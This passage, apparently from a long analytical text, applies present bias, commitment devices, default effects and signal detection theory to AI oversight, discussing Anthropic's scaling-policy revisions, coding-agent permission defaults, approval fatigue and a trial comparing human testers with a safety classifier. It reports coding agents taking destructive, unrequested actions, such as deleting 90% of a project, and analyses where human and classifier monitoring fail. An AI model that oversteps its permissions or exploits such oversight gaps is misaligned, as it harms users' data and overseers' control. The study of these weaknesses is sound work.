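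Albers and Kraft also show that well-placed penalties never have to be imposed, because the threat is enough. Placement matters because a penalty on a late step also makes the earlier steps less attractive. Suppose a team can run tests for 3 units of effort and then write either a short note for 1 or a full report for 4. Finishing is worth 9, which the team discounts to 4.5 because β = 0.5. Without penalties, the team perceives a total effort of 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is less than 4.5, so it runs the tests and writes the short note.

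Management wants full reports and imposes a charge of 4 on short notes. A team that had already run the tests would now write the full report, because its burden is 4, compared with 5 for a short note and 4.5 for no report. But before testing, the team sees a burden of 3 for the tests plus 2 for the later report, which it discounts by half. That total of 5 is more than the 4.5 for no report, so the team never runs the tests and management gets no report. Adding a charge of 1, due immediately from any team that skips the tests, would fix this, and no team would end up paying either charge.

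The size of a penalty matters too. In *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias*, Ma, Meir and colleagues (2020) discuss no-shows at fitness studios and clinics. A small fee has no effect, and a large one drives people away. They also note that naive people generally decline commitment devices, so they propose building the penalty into the booking system, where it helps naive people as well. For AI, this is an argument for legal requirements, since a voluntary scheme will mostly attract developers who already doubt that they will keep their commitments.

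### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if the safeguards are not ready.

His main example is a model that could guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer would commit to release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and to store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could meet neither condition would not release the model or even keep it.

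Nobody can test for this capability directly, since the ideal experiment would have novices build a real weapon. Evaluators use easier tasks instead, such as questions on biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the dangerous capability. Because the tests are easier than the real task, a commitment can take effect before the model gets that far.

Such commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about when, or whether, a capability will arrive can still agree to them. Those who expect it soon also expect safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never expect to pay for little beyond the tests. But signing is weak evidence of resolve, because the safeguards can seem a distant expense to a naive developer too. The promise becomes a commitment device only if someone else can stop the developer from going ahead or make doing so expensive.

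Safety commitments that become burdensome only after a test finds a dangerous capability give developers a reason to test late or lightly. Anthropic (2023) guarded against this in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by promising to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months.

### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could meet those requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It expected the next level, ASL-3, to impose "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A sophisticated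 planner would do the same, because making a pause less expensive reduces the later temptation to avoid it.

The policy dealt with competitors in a footnote about how to measure risk. Anthropic would judge its models as if other companies' language models did not exist, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The fact that other models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in which Anthropic could envisage loosening the restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

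In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described its protocols as ones it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause pledge perhaps their most notable aspect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

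Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic commits to delay highly capable models in two situations: it has a significant lead, or its close rivals all have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
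| Rivals go ahead without safeguards | No excuse | A possible reason to continue, which Anthropic must explain in a published Risk Report |
| Who approves changes to the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

When Anthropic leads, its commitment to delay lasts only until it no longer believes its lead is significant. Version 3.0 also adds a duty to publish Risk Reports every three to six months and sometimes submit them to outside reviewers. If a decision to go ahead is based largely on the risks that rivals pose anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, must approve the report.

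### The case for time inconsistency, and the defence

According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe the change "amounts to Anthropic having broken its commitments". Some go further and consider such commitments worthless; in thezvi's words, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Accusing Anthropic of time inconsistency is different from accusing it of breaking a promise. A company can break a promise for a good reason, and a person can be inconsistent about a plan they never promised to anyone. The accusation of time inconsistency is that Anthropic changed its mind only because the sacrifice its commitment required had come closer. For this to be true, the same people must have made both decisions, with the same aims and no relevant new information, and the change must have come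 as the sacrifice approached.

The first premise is roughly true of the leadership and uncertain for everyone else. Both editions give the board the power to approve changes after consulting the Trust, and Dario Amodei led the company throughout. But a company's board, staff and investors can change in two and a half years, and a group can reverse itself because the balance among its members shifts, even if none of them changes their mind.

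The aims are harder to compare. Anthropic now argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It says that if one developer pauses and the others do not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, the aim was always to prevent catastrophe, and the 2023 policy was a poor measure of that because it looked only at one company's models. A critic can reply that Anthropic considered rivals in 2023 and decided that their conduct should not count. Anthropic used the phrase "race to the bottom" in the 2023 edition to explain why it would disregard rivals' models, and uses it in the 2026 edition to explain why some of its promises depend on what rivals do.

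The defence depends most on new information. Rivals had not paused, but none had exploited a pause by Anthropic either, because Anthropic had not paused. The company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but says "it looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it", so its reason is a forecast. Forecasts can improve, and Anthropic (2026) presents the revision as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. But it was already clear in 2023 that AI companies compete, so the new information would have to be that rivals were less likely to follow than Anthropic had thought.

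Suppose, for illustration, that a pause does 4 units of later good if rivals also hold back and 1 unit of immediate harm if they don't. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance that rivals hold back is above 20%. An overseer with β = 0.75 who decides on the day counts the later good as only 3 units, so requires a chance above 25%. Present bias of that size could reverse an earlier decision to pause without new information only if the chance was between 20% and 25% all along. If Anthropic put the chance at 50% in 2023 and 10% in 2026, an unbiased company with the same estimates would also have changed its policy.

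The change came when more demanding levels were in sight. Version 3.0 discusses models that could automate much AI research, and recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers. This timing is consistent with present bias, but an honest revision would probably come at the same time, because a company has its best information about a decision just before it is due. Two facts favour the view that the revision was honest. Anthropic had put ASL-3 protections in place by then, so it had already borne one round of costs under the old policy. It also changed the pledge in advance, whereas in the β–δ model a reversal comes only when the cost is immediate. The second fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because preparing for a pause takes money and staff time straight away.

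Defenders can also argue that the plan was always to work through regulation. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper listed "prototyping, battle-testing, and building consensus around a potential framework for regulation" among the benefits of if-then commitments. By that measure the policies had some success. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

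This is a better account of what some supporters hoped for than of what Anthropic promised. The 2023 pledge did not make a pause depend on legislation, and the word "unilaterally" is hard to reconcile with a plan that needed everyone else to join. The strongest defence would be that the promise was a temporary substitute for law, and that the law was later passed. For that defence to work, the laws would have to require what the pledge had promised, including delay when safeguards are not ready.

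On the public evidence, Anthropic withdrew a promise that did not mention rivals, but followed the procedure it had announced. It is much less certain that present bias was the cause. The premise that there was no new information is the weakest of the four, and commercial incentives could have led a company with no present bias (a β of 1) to the same decision.

### Evidence that would settle it

Escape clauses written in advance are the best evidence, because companies set the terms before they knew when they would want to use them. Anthropic did not claim in 2026 that a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe, so its revision falls outside the exception in version 1.0. The 2024 and 2025 editions deserve the same scrutiny. If either already let the company lower its safeguards when a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, Anthropic had changed its mind well before 2026, and a critic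 would have to show that the burden of keeping the commitment was already near then.

Requiring an outside body to agree to any change would also help. A body that earns nothing from the next model has no immediate loss to avoid, so its approval would suggest that the reasons for the change were good. The policy only requires the board to consult the Trust about a revision. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The Trust can therefore have outsiders check how the company applies its policy, but the policy gives it no veto over revisions.

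Dated forecasts would directly test the claim about new information. In 2023, Anthropic promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training it. Similar forecasts, made in 2023 and again in 2026, of how likely rivals were to adopt comparable safeguards would show whether the company's beliefs changed enough to justify the revision. Minutes showing that work on the revision began when a particular test was about to require a pause would be evidence against the claim.

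If a company revises its rules in response to real information, the revisions should sometimes tighten them. The record is mixed. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic replaced an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards with a checkpoint and lengthened the test interval from three months to six, but it also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026. Comparing all nine would show whether the requirements Anthropic relaxed were the ones closest to taking effect.

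After adopting the new terms, Anthropic moved the start of a training run from November to January. This decision, like OpenAI's to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, suggests that a developer can delay on its own for a while, though two months is much less than the open-ended pause pledged in 2023. A harder test would come if Anthropic had a clear lead and its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 still commits it to delay in that case, but lets the company judge whether its lead is significant.

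## Default effects and what happens when the overseer does nothing

The default in an oversight arrangement is what happens if nobody acts. Every arrangement has one, even if nobody chose it deliberately. An overseer can change it, for example by setting a system to go offline on Friday unless someone has run the safety test. People tend to stay with defaults, so whoever sets one influences decisions that others appear to make.

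### Measuring a default effect

A default effect is the difference in an option's uptake between two situations that differ only in the default. Suppose a coding agent can ask its user before each action or work without asking. Let A be the automatic setting and M the manual one. The default effect is then

D = P(A, when A is the default) − P(A, when M is the default),

where P is the share of users who end up with setting A. If 80% of users run the agent automatically when it starts that way, and 30% do so when it starts in manual mode, D is 50 percentage points. The 80% alone would tell us nothing about D, since all of those users might have picked the automatic setting anyway. To measure D, researchers have to assign the default at random, or find a change that reached some people and not others, and everything else has to stay the same, including how people switch.

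A default effect is a bias only when people keep a default even though switching would serve their own aims well enough to be worth the effort. Changing a setting takes time, and a user who would gain too little to justify that time is right to leave it alone.

### Why people stay with a default

One explanation is the effort of switching. The user has to find the setting, learn what the alternatives do and perhaps edit a file. If effort is the cause, the default effect should shrink when switching becomes easier and be smallest among people with strong preferences.

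People may also take a default as advice. New users of a coding agent have some reason to think its makers chose a sensible starting mode. If this explains the effect, it should be larger among beginners than among experts and disappear if users learn that the setting was chosen at random.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which 50 analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to judge a fictional advisory programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers randomly chose which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts went along with the agent in 86% of decisions, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance. A silent default probably has less influence, because the agent argued for its choices.

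The default may also serve as the reference point from which people count gains and losses. Suppose the automatic setting saves a user time worth 8 units and gives up safety worth 5, so an unbiased person would prefer it. A user who counts losses double would keep whichever setting they started with. Starting from manual approval, they would weigh a gain of 8 against a loss of 10. Starting from the automatic setting, they would weigh a gain of 5 against a loss of 16. If this explanation is right, the default effect should persist even when switching is free and nobody reads the default as advice. It should fade when people have to choose between two options and neither is marked as the current one.

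People may also postpone changing the default, just as they keep putting off a safety test until next week. If changing a setting takes six minutes and would save a minute and a half every week, a naive user with β = 0.75 never changes it and loses 78 minutes in a year. If postponement is the cause, many people who stay with the default should say they intend to change it, and requiring them to choose on the spot should remove much of the effect.

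Several of these causes can operate at once, and they call for different responses. An easier settings menu reduces the effort of switching, but users who take the default as a recommendation will still follow it.

### How large the effects are

The classic field evidence comes from pensions. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a change from employees ticking a box to join a savings plan to ticking a box to stay out. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees hired before and after one American company made this change. Fewer than half of the earlier group had joined the plan, compared with 86% of the later group.

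Johnson and Goldstein (2003) found a similar gap in an experiment on organ donation, which Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us* summarises. They asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new American state. 42% chose to be donors when the state's default was not to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. This 40-point effect was on an imagined decision.

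*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average default effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Columbia Business School, where the team worked, translates this into a gap of about 27% in how often people choose the preselected option. That figure fits a case where opinion is evenly divided, since a shift of 0.68 standard deviations then raises uptake from 37% to 63%. For an option that only 5% of people would otherwise choose, the same shift raises uptake to about 17%. A default is therefore unlikely to get most people to choose something that hardly anyone wants.

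The studies behind this average differ widely. White and colleagues (*The Limits of Defaults*, 2021) point out that nearly all the variation among the pooled results (98%) reflects real differences rather than sampling error, and that many of the studies found no effect or a negative one. A rough calculation from the published interval suggests that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.6. The effect in a new setting could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1.8, and it would be negative in about one setting in eight.

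Publication bias may also have inflated the average. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes in how people meet a choice that leave all the options open. The average effect was 0.43, and it was larger for nudges that change the structure of the choice, as defaults do. Maier and colleagues replied the same year, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, that the adjusted average was 0.04. That average covers many kinds of nudge, so some may still work well, and the pension results are too large for selective reporting to explain easily. Still, it would be prudent to expect an effect smaller than 0.68 in a new setting. An effect half that size would move an evenly divided group only from 43% to 57%.

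Time pressure seems to account for some of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one of them preregistered with a nationally representative sample, and a pooled analysis that added four pilot studies. Defaults favouring an action worked better when people had little time to decide, and had a trivial advantage or none when people had more time. A default should therefore influence a developer in the middle of a task more than a release committee that meets for an afternoon. This is an inference, because no published trial seems to have randomly assigned a default to people overseeing AI.

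### Defaults in the oversight of AI

Every coding agent starts in some permission mode, so its overseer has a default from the moment of installation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the starting rules of six agents. The table shows each agent's rules for its built-in file tools and whether it runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach.

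| Agent | Changing files in the project | Files elsewhere on the computer | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | On, but the user can waive it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but the user can waive it |

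A developer who moved from Gemini CLI to Cursor and kept the default settings in both would go from approving every such change to approving none, even if their attitude to risk stayed the same.

Another default determines what happens when nobody answers an approval request. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code currently denies any call that needs approval in an unattended run unless the user has approved it in advance, for example through a rule. Inc. Russia describes the same principle in Claude Duet, an assistant Anthropic introduced on 21 October 2026. Claude Duet keeps working while its user is away, but it shows the user any message, payment, signature or deletion and waits for consent.

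The stopping rule also gives the right default for an unanswered request if we replace stopping with refusal. If refusing a harmless action wastes 0.01 units and allowing a dangerous one does 4 units of harm, an unanswered request should be refused whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.01/4.01, or about one in 400. If a refusal would ruin a night's work, wasting 0.5 units, the threshold rises to 11%. Refusal is therefore a sensible default for requests to delete a database, but not for requests to read a file.

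Refusing or waiting when the overseer doesn't respond also affects which permission mode people choose. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the old manual default "purposefully conservative" but acknowledged that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. People who want to leave the agent running overnight therefore have a strong reason to turn off permission requests altogether.

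A model release can go ahead on the planned date unless someone objects, or wait until someone approves it. Suppose 10% of releases have a serious fault, and a busy reviewer examines only 70% of them but finds every fault in those. If unexamined releases go ahead by default, 3% of all releases go out with a fault. If they wait by default, none do, but the 27% of releases that are sound and unexamined are delayed needlessly. Waiting is the better default if a faulty release does more than nine times as much damage as a needless delay. This advantage disappears if the reviewer approves the waiting releases without examining them.

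Little is public about how AI companies treat an overseer's silence at this stage. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, inaction counts as refusal for Risk Reports that need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The European Commission's power to recall a model has the opposite default, since the model stays on the market until officials act.

Business customers face a similar choice when a supplier adds a feature. Anthropic has combined its chat service with Cowork, which can run code and work with files. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reports that the combination is off by default for existing organisations but is due to be on by default from 16 November. If an administrator does nothing, the organisation will go without the feature until that date and have it from then on.

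### Users who left a cautious default

Claude Code offers the best public data on how overseers respond to a cautious default. Until August 2026, it asked by default for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction that can do almost anything on the computer). *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% had used the mode that bypasses the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

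Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. These appear to be shares of all active users, since they add up to almost 49.5%, the share who wrote a rule. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost any action.

These are departures from the default, so they limit how large its effect can be. If 25% of sessions start in bypass mode under a cautious default, making bypass the default could raise that share by at most 75 points. For the looser measure, at least one use of bypass or "don't ask again", the maximum increase is 38 points. The actual effect could be anywhere below these limits, because some people who kept the manual setting wanted it and others never got around to changing it.

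More experienced users depart from the default more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users may have learned where the setting is, come to trust the agent or grown tired of the prompts, and people who dislike the product probably leave before their 750th session. Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

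Users who depart from the default haven't necessarily made a considered choice either, since present bias favours the immediate relief of clicking "don't ask again". Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in 80 of them (28%) the user had turned on automatic approval. These reports show that agents have misused files under the loosened settings, but not that automatic approval is more dangerous than manual approval, because nobody knows what share of all work on those agents ran that way.

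### The change of August 2026

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. In this mode, Claude Code sends most potentially harmful actions to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one, instead of asking the user. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode, as Hall (2026) also reported in *PSA*. Anthropic justified the change partly by citing tests in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Auto mode remained optional at first for business customers and those who pay by use. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

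Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode, the new default, replaces a prompt and also suspends the broad rules users had written, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. In an unattended run, the process ends because nobody can answer. Auto mode is therefore stricter than before for a user who had been bypassing every check, but it removes a safeguard for someone who had read every request.

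Anthropic has published no figure for how many users switched back to manual approval, so the size of the default effect is unknown. Even with that figure, the effect would be hard to isolate, because other changes could also have raised the use of auto mode. The company stopped charging those plans for the classifier a week before the switch, publicised its safety results and asked some users who had set their own default whether they wanted to change it. The business customers whose default stayed the same for a while offer a rough comparison, but they differ from individual subscribers, and their administrators may choose the mode for users.

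The one-time question at least gave people an occasion to choose. Anyone who declined kept their old setting, and anyone who had been meaning to change it could do so with one answer. People who had never set a default got a notice and went into auto mode automatically. They deserve the most attention, because if a large share of them stay in auto mode, the reason could be satisfaction, trust in Anthropic's judgement or inattention.

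Treating the default as advice could mislead users. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The default mode is the same there as for a weekend project, so a user who looks only at the setting will not know that the advice differs.

### When a strict default protects

A simple model shows which users will keep whichever setting is the default. Let b be a user's net benefit from having the automatic setting rather than the manual one, in minutes over the time they expect to use the agent, so b is negative for users who prefer manual approval. Let c be the effort of switching, also in minutes. If manual is the default, users switch to automatic when b > c. If automatic is the default, they switch to manual when b < −c. Users with b between −c and c keep either default,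 so the default effect D equals the share of users in that range.

Suppose b is spread evenly from −20 to 60 minutes and switching takes c = 5 minutes. Then 69% of users end up with the automatic setting under a manual default and 81% under an automatic default, so D is 12.5 points. If c is 20 minutes, the shares are 50% and 100%, and D is 50 points. In Claude Code, a user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, so c is small for anyone who knows about it. If D were still large there, effort could hardly explain all of it.

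In the model, users are also most likely to keep a default when they care least about the setting. This can be harmful because b includes only what matters to the user. A developer may be indifferent between two settings while the employer, whose customer records are at stake, is not. Ludwig and colleagues add that people may keep a default mindlessly or out of confusion, so keeping it reveals little about what is good for them.

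So far, the user has had only two settings. With three, a strict default can backfire, because someone who finds it too burdensome may not move to the sensible middle setting. Suppose the strict setting prompts the user about every action, the middle one about one in ten, and the third about none. Each prompt takes five seconds to answer, and a user turns all checks off if the prompts take more than 15 minutes a week.

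With a strict default, a light user with 60 actions a week spends 5 minutes on checks and keeps the setting. A heavy user with 600 actions would spend 50 minutes, so they turn off all checks, but they would accept the moderate setting, which takes them 5 minutes. Suppose the expected harm per user is 2 units under the strict setting, 5 under the moderate one and 10 with no checks. If s is the share of heavy users, average harm is 2(1 − s) + 10s = 2 + 8s with the strict default and 5 with the moderate default, which both groups keep. The strict default is safer only if s is below 37.5%.

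| Share of heavy users | Harm with a strict default | Harm with a moderate default | Harm with a strict default if heavy users move to the moderate setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 37.5% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The Claude Code data could support either default, depending on which figure is used for the share of users who turn everything off. At 25%, the share of sessions that started in bypass mode, the strict default gives an average harm of 4.0, which is lower than the moderate default's. At 62%, it gives 7.0, which is higher. The 25% figure fits the model better, since the 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" only once. However, the harm figures are invented, and the harm of 2 for the strict setting assumes that users read what they approve. If users stop reading prompts out of habit and the true figure is 5, the strict default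 never does better than the moderate one.

The last column has the lowest harm in every row, which suggests keeping the strict default and making the moderate setting the easiest one to switch to. Claude Code had a similar arrangement between March and August 2026, with manual approval as the default and auto mode as an option. A quarter of sessions in June still started with the checks bypassed, but this is weak evidence against the idea because auto mode began as a preview on a single plan and Anthropic doesn't break down the June figures by plan.

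Present bias makes cautious defaults easier to leave than permissive ones. Suppose manual review takes a user 6 units of effort now and prevents 7 units of expected harm later, so it is worthwhile. With a present-bias factor of β = 0.75, the user counts the later harm as only 5.25, less than the effort of reviewing. A user who starts with manual review will turn it off, and one who starts without it will not turn it on. Both end up unprotected, against their own aims. A company that sets a permissive default and relies on careful users to tighten it will therefore see fewer of them do so than it expects.

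Making the strict setting harder to leave would keep more people on it, but in the example each heavy user would lose 50 minutes a week, and some would move to a product that took less of their time. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who needed an exception to the deletion protection so that the agent could tidy up duplicate files. The user removed the protection for every later job too, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

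A narrower rule avoids much of this. Anthropic lets an organisation require approval for every call to certain connected tools, even when the user has bypassed the other checks. If such a rule covered one action in a hundred, the heavy user would get six prompts a week and spend 30 seconds answering them.

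## Repeated approval and the decline of scrutiny

A coding agent that asks before every action protects its user only if the user reads the requests. A developer may get dozens or hundreds of them a day, nearly all harmless, and most users approve nearly all of them. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users have stopped reading the requests or are reading them and finding nothing wrong.

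### How an overseer comes to approve something dangerous

Automation bias leads an overseer to accept an action because the machine proposed it, so it can affect even the first request. According to *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, pilots in flight simulators made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them, even though they had the information to catch the mistake.

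Approval fatigue develops only with repetition. A developer may read the first ten requests of the day and click through the hundredth. A break could restore their attention, but not skill lost over months. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails.

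People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when no machine has recommended anything, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, and they missed a smaller percentage when cancerous images were more common. Taking a majority vote of seven students didn't help, and seemed to make the misses slightly worse. A majority vote is usually wrong when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

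None of these is a default effect, because the overseers act by approving the command, and doing nothing would leave it unapproved. A default effect could still add to the problem if the screen has "approve" already highlighted, and removing the highlight would show how much it adds.

| Pattern | What the overseer does | What makes it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Default effect | Does nothing, so the preset outcome follows | Switching takes effort |
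| Automation bias | Approves because the machine proposed it | The machine is usually right |
| Approval fatigue | Approves with less and less checking | Many earlier requests |
| Prevalence effect | Looks, but misses the danger | Dangerous requests are rare |

A developer using a coding agent faces the last three conditions at once, so a single mistaken approval rarely shows which pattern was responsible.

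### The trial with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a trial of how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

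The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
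| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, about 5%. Having a tester review the commands the classifier let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people overseeing AI, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic has not said whether it randomised the command's position. If it did not, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

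The results also call for caution because Anthropic was studying its own product and published them in the same article that announced auto mode as the new default. The testers had no real project to lose, and one who assumed that the test environment was disposable would have had little reason to refuse anything. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, in which case the trial would understate the problem.

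Anthropic's data from real projects show a similar pattern. The company had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A serious action was one about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

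In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and by August the figure was 97%. Many users had written rules that suppress some prompts, and others had moved to auto mode, so both the prompts and the people answering them had changed. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users had grown more tired.

Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, the outlines it presents before starting a task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than individual commands. That is probably right, but perfectly attentive users would also reject more plans than commands, because people often disagree about how to do a task and seldom have reason to object to a routine command.

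### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why an overseer might miss a danger. The overseer may have poor sensitivity, which means it can't tell dangerous commands from safe ones, or a high criterion, which means it needs a lot of suspicion before refusing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, and *Beyond Accuracy* applies the theory to language models acting as overseers.

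The theory assumes that every command arouses some suspicion in the overseer. The level of suspicion follows a bell curve across harmless commands and the same curve, shifted upwards, across dangerous ones. The sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the overseer starts refusing, measured from halfway between the centres. If c is 0, the overseer refuses whenever suspicion is above the halfway point, and if c is positive, they refuse only at a higher level.

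Both numbers come from two rates. The hit rate is the share of dangerous commands that the overseer refuses, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless commands that they refuse. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

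Anthropic's trial provides a hit rate of 13.6% but no false alarm rate, because the company did not report how often testers refused harmless commands. If we substitute the 3% refusal rate from ordinary use, purely for illustration, z(0.136) = −1.10 and z(0.03) = −1.88, which gives a sensitivity of 0.78 and a criterion of 1.49. An overseer with this sensitivity who saw a dangerous and a harmless command side by side would pick out the dangerous one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The calculation mixes paid testers with ordinary users, and some refusals in ordinary use probably had nothing to do with danger.

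A similar rough calculation puts the classifier far ahead, with a sensitivity of about 3.9 and a criterion of about 0.7. It uses the 89% from the August trial and the results of tests that Anthropic published in March, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. The classifier does less well against real mistakes. In the same tests, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in staff sessions.

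Testers' refusals of harmful commands fell from 17% in the early prompts to 5% in the late ones, but we can't tell why without knowing how often they refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, their sensitivity fell from 0.93 to 0.24, which would suggest that they had stopped reading. If their sensitivity stayed at 0.78, their criterion for refusing rose from about 1.3 to 2.0, and their refusals of harmless commands fell from about 4% to under 1%.

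The bell curves may also be the wrong model. Anyone who reads a "clearly dangerous" command should easily spot the danger, so a sensitivity of 0.78 seems low. Perhaps the testers read about one prompt in seven, judged those correctly, and approved the rest unread. The 0.78 would then average two very different states of attention, and the remedy would be to get people to read the prompts, since they judge them correctly when they do.

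Even someone who reads an approval prompt can't always judge it. Zhong and colleagues found that the prompt was uninformative in 31 of the 290 reports of agents misusing files, for example because the user had to approve a setup script without seeing what it would do. By the distinction drawn at the start, a mistaken approval in such a case comes from missing information.

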